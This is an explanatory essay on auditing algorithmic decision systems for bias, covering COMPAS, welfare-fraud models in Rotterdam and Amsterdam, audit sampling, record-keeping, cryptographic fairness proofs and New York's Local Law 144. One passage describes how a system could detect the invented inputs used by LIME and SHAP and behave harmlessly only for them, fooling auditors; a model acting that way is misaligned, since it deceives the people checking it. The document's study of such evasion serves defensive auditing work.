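Reporters could test COMPAS without its formula because they had defendants' race and outcomes. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used Florida's open-records law to get the scores from the Broward County sheriff's office, which also recorded race. They then matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth. The table covers the black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in the data. A flag means a score of 5 or more.

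| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended, as recorded | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the vendor of COMPAS, mostly disagreed about which rows of the table mattered. ProPublica concluded from the unequal error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe cited the last row, replying that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

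Chouldechova's identity explains why both could be right. It also implies that COMPAS could bring the false positive rate for black defendants down to that for white defendants, while keeping flags equally reliable, only by failing to flag about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova also checked whether differences between the defendants explained the gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

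The reliability of COMPAS ratings differed much more between women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who assumes the rating means the same for both therefore overestimates the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

The outcome data also have weaknesses. Police records show who was charged with a new crime, which is not the same as who committed one. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, that group's rate of reoffending looks higher than it is.

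ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data, and others could find the mistake because ProPublica had published the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the figures on how reliable a flag is but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

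ProPublica's *Machine Bias* objected that outsiders could not see what was causing the racial disparity in COMPAS risk scores, because the formula was secret. Publishing the formula might have identified the inputs responsible, but it would not have settled whether fairness requires equal reliability or equal error rates.

### Rotterdam: the whole model but not the outcomes

Journalists investigated a machine-learning model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to detect welfare fraud. The city built it with the consultancy Accenture and used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. On average, the city referred the 1,000 with the highest scores for investigation. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

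The newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked authorities across Europe for such models, and only Rotterdam handed over the model itself. The city also supplied the source code but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It then accidentally disclosed most of that data in the code behind some charts.

The reporters could therefore run the model themselves. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. The model flagged about 1.25 times as many people in the all-female copy. When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor instead of good, it flagged about 2.2 times as many. About 20 of the inputs concerned language, which the reporters considered the strongest proxy for ethnicity in the data.

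The method also separates an input's own effect from the effects of facts that tend to accompany it. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. But when the reporters changed only whether people had a child, the ratio was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts about parents, such as their past relationships. However, changing a single fact can produce very rare combinations, such as a pensioner with a toddler.

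Some of the problems were visible in the training data but not in the model. Age affected the score more than any other input, and young people got higher scores. Those higher scores were based on little evidence, because the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

The accidental disclosure did not include the column showing who had broken the rules, so the reporters couldn't calculate the model's error rates or the reliability of its flags for any group. They could only compare how often it flagged different groups. Even with almost complete access to the model, they could apply only one of the three kinds of test, and that one can't show whether a higher rate of flags reflects a real difference in rule-breaking.

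Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to check whether certain groups were overrepresented among the people flagged, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city suspended the model in 2021, after external auditors had criticised it and the city's own later assessments had found bias that it couldn't remove. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have identified the biases beforehand by examining the model's categories. That seems right for the language inputs, which anyone could have questioned after reading the list of inputs. But the list wouldn't have shown how strongly those inputs affected the result, or that having a child had so little effect by itself.

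### Amsterdam: safeguards and a reversed bias

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose curves a person can read. The model used 15 inputs, which excluded sex, nationality, age and likely proxies for them, such as postal codes. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and consulted data protection bodies, outside experts and welfare recipients.

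The city also compared the model's mistakes across groups before using it on anyone. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and totals from the city, gives these results for the first version. A flag counts as wrong if there was no reason to investigate the application.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
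| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model appears harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. Officials chose the third row as their measure of fairness because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the second because they thought it concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. For the example lender, the measure in the third row would be 8% for one group and 16% for the other, since the lender wrongly refuses 80 out of 1,000 people in the first and 160 out of 1,000 in the second.

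To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other applications. The difference in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the share of flags that were wrong differed more between the groups than before, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew.

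In the summer of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers' choices. In November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

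Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half the training cases had deserved investigation, compared with about 7% of the cases that caseworkers normally flagged. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones. Although people could read the model's curves and had tested it on past applications, they didn't foresee what it would do that summer.

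The city also found bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Few organisations examine their staff's decisions this way before they introduce a model. Without doing so, the city could not have known whether the software was better or worse than its staff.

The public record of the project is incomplete. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Yet a version last changed in September 2025 still stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it didn't mention the result of the pilot.

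### Whether explanations can show that a model is fair

When outcomes are missing, an auditor might turn to the lender's explanations of individual decisions instead. If these never mention ethnicity or an obvious proxy, the lender might seem fair.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews more than 300 publications and concludes that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a system is fair. One reason is that a dishonest company could rig them. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on invented people, who are often unrealistic. A lender's software could recognise these people and apply a harmless formula to them while discriminating against real applicants, and the explanations would then describe the harmless formula. The paper also cites evidence that explanations tend to be less accurate for minorities, so the people most at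 risk of discrimination may get the least reliable account of how they were treated.

Their conclusion is about proving that a model is fair. An explanation can still provide evidence that a model is unfair, as the tests on language did in Rotterdam. An auditor learns much more from finding that a fact such as poor Dutch raises the score than from finding nothing suspicious.

Some researchers compare explanations across groups. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's SHAP values alone. If the second model predicts better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even if it approves them at the same rate.

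Suppose women who apply to the lender have on average spent two years less in their jobs than men but earn 5,000 euros more. They lose four points for time in the job and gain four for income, so the average scores are equal. The SHAP values would still differ between women and men, and the second model could use them to guess an applicant's sex. By Ferrara's definition, the lender violates equal treatment because its formula depends indirectly on sex. But many people would say the lender treats everyone equally, since it gives the same points for the same facts.

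Popoola and Sheppard instead require that people who are alike in every fact relevant to the task get the same kind of explanation, whatever their group. The lender's formula meets this condition if years in the job are relevant to repayment and may fail it if they aren't. Either way, someone has to decide which facts a lender may properly consider, and they can't decide that from the explanations.

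### What disclosure adds

Disclosure lets outsiders take part in these decisions. Amsterdam stated which fairness measure it had chosen and why, and released enough figures for others to calculate the remaining measures. Lighthouse Reports could therefore show that the correction had made the model less fair by other measures and for parents. ProPublica's COMPAS data likewise let Northpointe's critics and defenders test their preferred measures on the same defendants.

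The example lender could publish its approval rates by group, its estimates of how many good payers it refuses, and the measure it tries to equalise. Unlike the formula alone, this information would allow a consumer association to argue that a false positive rate of 26.7% is too high even if refusals are equally reliable across groups. It would also allow the lender to reply that lowering the rate to 10% would nearly double the number of defaults among borrowers from the second group.

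Openness can also lead people to reject a system. Amsterdam presented its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, whose comments led the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, partly because it considered scoring every applicant disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with its tests. Equalising the rate of wrong flags across groups could not have answered the council's objection, because it did not want an algorithm to score applicants at all.

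## Auditing decisions

An auditor can check thousands of scores, including those of people who never complained, while a refused applicant can check only one. Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish three kinds of auditor in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An internal auditor works for the organisation, an external auditor is an outsider it hires, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, has no contract with it. Internal auditors usually see the most, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that organisations rarely publish internal auditors' findings and that outsiders don't regard these auditors as independent.

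### How an audit runs

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether the example lender applied its formula correctly last year. The auditor first needs a criterion, for instance that no more than 1% of scores may be wrong. If nobody sets it in advance, the lender can argue that whatever number of errors the audit finds is acceptable.

The auditor then gets access to the year's applications and to every version of the formula the lender used. The auditor draws 300 applications at random from the full list, so that the lender can't choose which ones to show, and recalculates each score. The example applicant's score is 48, which matches the file. If the payslip in the file shows an income of 55,000 euros instead of 40,000, the arithmetic is right but the decision is wrong. If 1% of all scores were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no wrong scores (0.99³⁰⁰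 ≈ 0.05). Finding no errors is therefore good evidence that the lender meets the criterion.

Recalculation shows only that the lender followed its own formula. The auditor has to compare scores with repayments to find out whether the formula predicts well, and compare decisions between groups to find out whether it affects them differently.

The audit report should state the criterion, what the auditor had access to, how the auditor drew the sample, the results, and anything the auditor could not check. The lender should then correct the wrong decisions and tell the people affected. Some months later, the auditor should draw a new sample to see whether the errors have stopped.

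Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a lender approves two groups equally often, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption has to supply that evidence. They will usually fail when there are few decisions to examine, so the choice of presumption matters most in those cases.

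### How many decisions to check

Suppose the lender approves 80% of one group and 70% of another. The number of decisions the auditor needs from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does.

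| Acceptance rates | Decisions needed per group | Random draw needed if one group is 5% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 291 | about 5,800 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 | about 21,800 |

Halving the gap nearly quadruples the number of files the auditor must review. The last column applies if the auditor can't tell which group an applicant belongs to before opening the file, and must keep drawing files until enough members of the smaller group turn up. About 3,400 draws would be enough for the ten-point gap, because the larger group's rate would then be known almost exactly. If the lender records the group, the auditor can pick 291 files from each.

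A small lender may not make enough decisions for an audit to detect a gap between groups reliably. If it receives 2,000 applications a year, 100 of them from the smaller group, an auditor who examined every one would still miss a real gap of ten points about four times in ten. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that there is no gap.

The numbers rise further if the law tolerates a small gap. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supervisor who accepts a gap of up to five points and acts only on good evidence of a larger one. The smaller group made up 18.8% of applicants. The table shows how often the supervisor would act.

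| Decisions sampled | Real gap of 7 points | Real gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13% | 34% |
| 8,192 | 41% | 97% |
| 32,768 | 89% | 100% |

### What each level of access can answer

An auditor may get much less than the lender's complete files. The table lists four kinds of access and what each would reveal about the lender.

| Access | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
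| Outputs only (black-box access) | Does the score change if only the missed payment changes? | What real applicants received |
| Decision records | Were past scores correct? How often did staff override them? Do acceptance rates differ? | Why years in the job count |
| Model and training data | How does the model reach a score? Which borrowers are missing from the old loan files? | What staff do with the score |
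| Staff and documents | Who chose the threshold of 60, and why? Did anyone test for bias? | Whether practice matches the account given |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need access to more than a system's outputs. A complex system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't test a model separately from a filter attached to it. A bad output shows that something is wrong, but seldom what caused it or how to fix it.

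An auditor who has the model's internal numbers can calculate which small change to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. The developers' documentation helps the auditor decide what to test. If the developers have already tested for one problem, the auditor can spend the time on others, and if they collected training data from an unrepresentative group, the auditor knows what kind of bias to look for.

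Companies object that such access would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their tests on the company's servers, through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model. They could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants, or under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to test a system's outputs. They point out that the other kinds of information don't determine how the system behaves, because developers can train very different models from the same data or with the same procedure. Around 2017, for example, one part of Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. An auditor who knew this could have asked the company to justify it, but could not have predicted exactly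 what users would see. Tests of the finished model show directly what it does. They are also cheaper, expose less of the company's technology, and still work after the company has rebuilt its model. Cen and Alur concede that such tests can't show what the developers intended or how careful they were.

The two positions overlap, since Casper and colleagues also find black-box tests useful and Cen and Alur accept that auditors often need more. Which side has the better case depends on the question. Auditors can use a large random sample of inputs to determine whether acceptance rates differ on average, without access to the model's internals. Such a sample is a poor way to rule out rare failures, so the argument for internal access is strong there. The dispute hardly matters for the example lender, because a few test applications reveal the whole formula.

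An auditor needs records to find out who applied, what staff typed in, and whether a manager reversed the result, because even unlimited tests of the model don't show these things.

### What has to be on file

To check the example applicant's refusal two years later, an auditor would need these entries:

- the inputs as the software received them, and where each came from
- the version of the formula
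- the score of 48
- the threshold in force that day
- any change an employee made, with a name and a reason
- the final decision and its date

Suppose the lender has since raised the penalty for a missed payment from 10 points to 12 and didn't record which version of the formula it used for each score. The auditor recalculates the score as 46, and nobody can tell whether the old score was a mistake or came from the earlier formula. If the lender doesn't record when staff change a decision, a loan officer's rejection of an applicant with 62 points looks like a software error.

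Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that log events automatically. Verma and colleagues list this duty alongside the duties to write and keep technical documentation. But the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a credit-scoring product could comply without recording every item above. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, although banks must follow the rules of financial services law. Six months is short for a lender that defines a good borrower as one who repays within five years. Like the other high-risk requirements, the logging duty applies to credit scoring only from December 2027.

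Verma and colleagues also describe why records are often poor. Developers work on several projects at once and tend to see documentation as slow and optional. Outside sectors such as healthcare, few rules specify what developers must write down.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

The audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers, shows how much an auditor can learn from records and can miss when they are incomplete. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

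The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst enters them in TalentClue, a platform the agency buys from another company. TalentClue returns a set of profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. The agency supplied its records, but neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people. Funding from an EU research project limited the audit to bias.

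Galdón-Clavell first compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force, then compared how often analysts shortlisted different groups, both overall and within salary bands, sectors, working hours and age groups. Finally, Galdón-Clavell repeated the comparison of women and men for each year. An impact ratio below 0.8 counted as a warning sign, and a statistical test showed whether chance could explain the difference.

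Overall, women and men seemed to do equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. The shortlists gave a different picture:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under 15,000 euros | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of 15,000 to 24,000 euros | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
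| Salary over 24,000 euros | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly for full-time and better-paid jobs. The vacancies matched to women also paid an average of 1,147 euros a year less, and the gap existed in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women.

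The evidence is weakest for some of the largest differences. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, but the data contain only 285 entries for non-binary candidates. Candidates from other EU countries reached the shortlist about half as often as Spanish ones, but 14.5% of the records don't give a country of origin and none include language skills. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group is 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

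The reassuring overall result is also uncertain, because the agency didn't systematically collect employers' final decisions. The salary bands are incomplete. Men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.9% is higher than their rate in any of the three bands, so many entries must fall outside the bands, presumably because the vacancy listed no salary.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine what caused the differences. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, what search terms they used, which candidates the platform left out, or why candidates were rejected. The data contain no qualifications or work experience, so the auditor couldn't compare women and men who were equally suited to a job. The platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates could each have contributed.

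The gap also narrowed over time. Men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017 and 1.3 points higher in 2022. But the overall rate halved over that period, from about 18% to 9%, which leaves less room for a gap. An auditor who looked at only one of those years would have reported a serious problem in 2017 or a minor one in 2022.

Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring between audits, a record of search terms, and contracts that give buyers access to a vendor's test results. Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. In a case like this one, however, the agency, not the provider, has the figures on who was shortlisted.

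### Looking for a less discriminatory model

An auditor who finds a gap between groups may ask whether the organisation could have avoided it. In American employment law, the answer can decide a case. The complainant first shows that a practice affects groups unequally. If the employer replies that the practice serves a real business need, the complainant must then show that an alternative would have met the same need with less discrimination. European law puts more of this burden on the organisation.

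If a lender uses a simple scorecard, an expert can look directly for an alternative. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, the lender's decisions are wrong for 480 of the 2,000 applicants, or 24%, and the groups' acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points. If the expert builds a scorecard that is also wrong for 24% of applicants but reduces the difference to 10 points, the lender has little reason to keep the old one.

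If the employer uses a huge model to judge video interviews, a complainant can't afford to build an alternative and may not get the data. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show that a better model exists without building it. The complainant trains several small models on a sample of the employer's data, each with a different penalty for unequal acceptance rates. Plotting each model's error against its gap in acceptance rates gives a curve of the best trade-offs small models can achieve. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how this curve shifts as models and datasets grow, which the complainant can use to estimate the curve for a model of the employer's size. If the employer's model is far from the estimated curve, a less discriminatory one should have been achievable.

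The employer would have to hand over test data, a small sample of the training data, and the approximate size of the model and of the full dataset, but not the model itself. The formula has seven unknown constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough to fit them. That is optimistic, because it would leave no results to check the fit. In their experiments they tried 100 penalties, three times each.

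The method was tested only on synthetic data, with 10,000 cases and 20 inputs, and the tests varied the size of the model but not of the dataset. The predicted curves were close to the real ones, though several different sets of constants fitted about equally well. Nobody yet knows whether a court would accept such an estimate. Even if a court didn't base its ruling on the estimate, it might order the employer to disclose more.

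### Making sure the auditor sees the real system

An organisation can show auditors behaviour that differs from what applicants experience. Auditors therefore need some evidence that the organisation doesn't control.

People affected by a lender's decisions can help an auditor check the lender's records. If applicants send the auditor their refusal letters, the auditor can find the same cases in the lender's files and check that the inputs and scores match those in the letters. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a digital version, in which each customer gives the auditor a code calculated from their request. If the company later alters its record of the request, the record will no longer match the code.

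The auditor can also choose the sample without warning, after the lender has fixed its list of applications. Uddin and colleagues propose using a public source of random numbers to select it. A bank could still remove awkward cases from the list beforehand, so they would have it register the whole list when it files its regular reports to the supervisor. They would also fix the examination dates in advance, because a supervisor who wanted to help a bank could otherwise wait for a random number that suited the bank.

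An auditor can also check the lender's files against independent data, for example by comparing the missed payments they list with the credit bureau's records. ProPublica did something similar when it matched COMPAS scores with court records.

### Proving a property without showing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check some claims about a model that its owner keeps secret. The lender first publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from its formula and a random number. Nobody can work out the formula from the code, but if the lender changes the formula, the code no longer matches.

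The lender can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone verify a statement about the committed file without learning anything else. For example, the lender could prove that the formula's acceptance rates for two groups in a given set of applications differ by less than ten percentage points. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit in which a financial institution proves that its credit scores come from the model it declared. *FairProof* (2024) uses commitments to ensure that a company applies the same model to every customer, and its certificates are only 43.5 kilobytes.

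Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an earlier method would need 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a small neural network with 62,000 learned numbers. The paper's own method took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million. It is faster because it calculates an upper limit for the gap from the network's weights and from facts about the population, such as how much average income differs between the groups, instead of running the network on individual cases. The limit holds for any set of people whom those facts describe. But if the lender used census averages and its applicants were unlike the general population, the supervisor would learn little from the proof about the lender's decisions.

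Uddin and colleagues tested proofs on real American mortgage applications from 2022, using a simple four-input model they had trained themselves. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches. Each batch took less than four seconds to prove, and checking all 32 proofs took less than two seconds. The proven gap between white and non-white applicants was 6.2 points, close to the 6.5 points in the full test data. This working version doesn't yet prove that the sample came from the bank's complete records.

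On the first attempt, one batch kept failing because of a single loan entry with an absurd value, probably a placeholder. After the team limited extreme values throughout the data, the gap in the full test data fell from 9.1 to 6.5 points. The proofs for the other 31 batches had gone through without any sign of trouble, since a proof only confirms that a calculation was done correctly and doesn't check whether the data were right.

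Proofs are much harder to produce for large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would need about two months to produce proofs for a sample of 5,800 decisions.

Attested hardware is a faster option. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's operator can't read, and can sign a statement of which program is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a system for an agency that uses a language model to help assess grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants don't tailor their proposals to the model. It registers a code for the approved model, criteria and instructions in advance. For each proposal,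 the processor then signs a record that links the submitted document, the text the model read, the model and criteria, the output and the time. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the approved model assessed the unaltered proposal and that nobody changed the result afterwards.

Bicakci gives no measurements of computational overhead. Uddin and colleagues describe the speed as close to normal, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the processor, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. Researchers have also broken this kind of processor protection before.

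Neither technique can show that a decision was good. Bicakci stresses that a biased model or a flawed set of criteria passes the check as easily as a sound one. If the lender proved that it had applied its committed formula to everyone, the supervisor still wouldn't know whether the income figures were true, whether years in the job are a fair criterion, or whether a loan officer had overruled the score. Someone also has to choose which fairness measure the proof uses, and a lender could pick one it passes.

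### Rights to evidence instead of explanations

Most of these methods help auditors and supervisors, who examine many decisions at once. Even if they find that the lender treats a group badly, a refused applicant still can't tell whether their own refusal was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that people in this position need evidence more than explanations. Someone who learns that their debts were too high for a loan understands the refusal but can't check the figure, try a different one, or compare their case with others.

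Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries and recorded whether the complainants had obtained evidence about the system. Among the disputes that had ended, complainants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they did not. Detailed explanations made no visible difference, as complainants who received them but no evidence failed in all four cases.

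These figures can't show that evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a case already looks strong. The way Stewart chose and classified the cases also favours the result. The regulators' actions had all produced a settlement or a formal finding before they were included, so every one was a success. In doubtful cases, Stewart counted people as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases can do more easily.

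Under the proposal, a person who receives an unfavourable decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own application and see how the score changes. Unlike with a counterfactual explanation, the applicant rather than the organisation would choose which facts to vary. The organisation would have to use the model version that made the decision and keep its logs for three years, and missing records would count against it. The proposal does not depend on these exact figures.

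In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old woman a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This increase would entitle her to an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference. She could also appeal if a change that shouldn't matter moved her more than 15 percentile points in the ranking. She would not automatically win, because the employer might have a legitimate reason.

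Stewart expects the limit of 50 queries to stop people from working out how the system makes decisions. The limit wouldn't protect a formula as simple as the example lender's, but complex models take far more queries to copy. For fraud detection, where people have more reason to game the system, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

The example applicant could use this right to check the figures in the refusal letter. If the lender had secretly added a penalty for people under 30, the applicant could detect it by changing the date of birth, provided the test version asks for one. But the applicant couldn't find out whether the lender had approved other people with a score of 48, because that information is in those people's files.

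## What happened when publication became compulsory

Rejected applicants rarely see an auditor's findings unless someone is required to publish them. In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. Britain and the Netherlands set up public registers of the algorithms that government bodies use. Researchers and official auditors have since checked how much information the law and the registers made public.

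### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council's law, *Int. No. 1894-A*, allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

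The auditor compares women with men, ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Hispanic women and white men. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from the share of its members selected. If the software scores people, the auditor uses the share who score above the median for all applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

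### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gave this phrase a narrow meaning. Under its rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), the law applies only if the employer does one of the following:

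- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

Suppose the example lender opens a branch in New York and buys software that scores job applicants. The lender needs an audit if its recruiters give the score a weight of 40% and the CV and the interview 30% each, but not if they give the score 30% and the other two 35% each. The software and the scores are the same in both cases, and applicants can't see the weights. Many recruiters never write such weights down, so the lender itself may not know whether it needs an audit.

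Employers make this judgement themselves, and the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge it. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, use the term in their title for what follows: an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They give seven possible explanations for an employer's silence:

- It uses no such software.
- It hasn't heard of the law.
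- It has decided that its software is not covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is withholding the results to avoid legal trouble.
- It sends its notices to candidates by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where hardly anyone will find them.

A website with no audit on it doesn't show whether the employer uses no software, which is legal, or is illegally withholding an unfavourable audit.

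### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Wright and colleagues checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Among 391 employers, they counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

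The students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Some employers put the documents in the footer of their website, others in a list of frequently asked questions or among privacy notices and diversity statements. On several pages that looked like notices, employers stated that they did not use such software or did not rely on it alone.

Nobody knows how many of the employers used software that the law covers, so we can't conclude that 95% of them broke it. The sample consisted largely of companies that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that its software was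 not covered.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and rejected candidates can use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence in such a suit. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

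The published figures fit that account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the usual warning level. Auditors in the companion study, however, thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Good software could also produce the published figures, but that would be hard to reconcile with the auditors' experience.

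### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
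| Sex or ethnicity missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No indication of the jobs concerned | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

The city's rule compares every group with the most successful one, so no ratio should be above 1. Some auditors had compared the groups with a different one.

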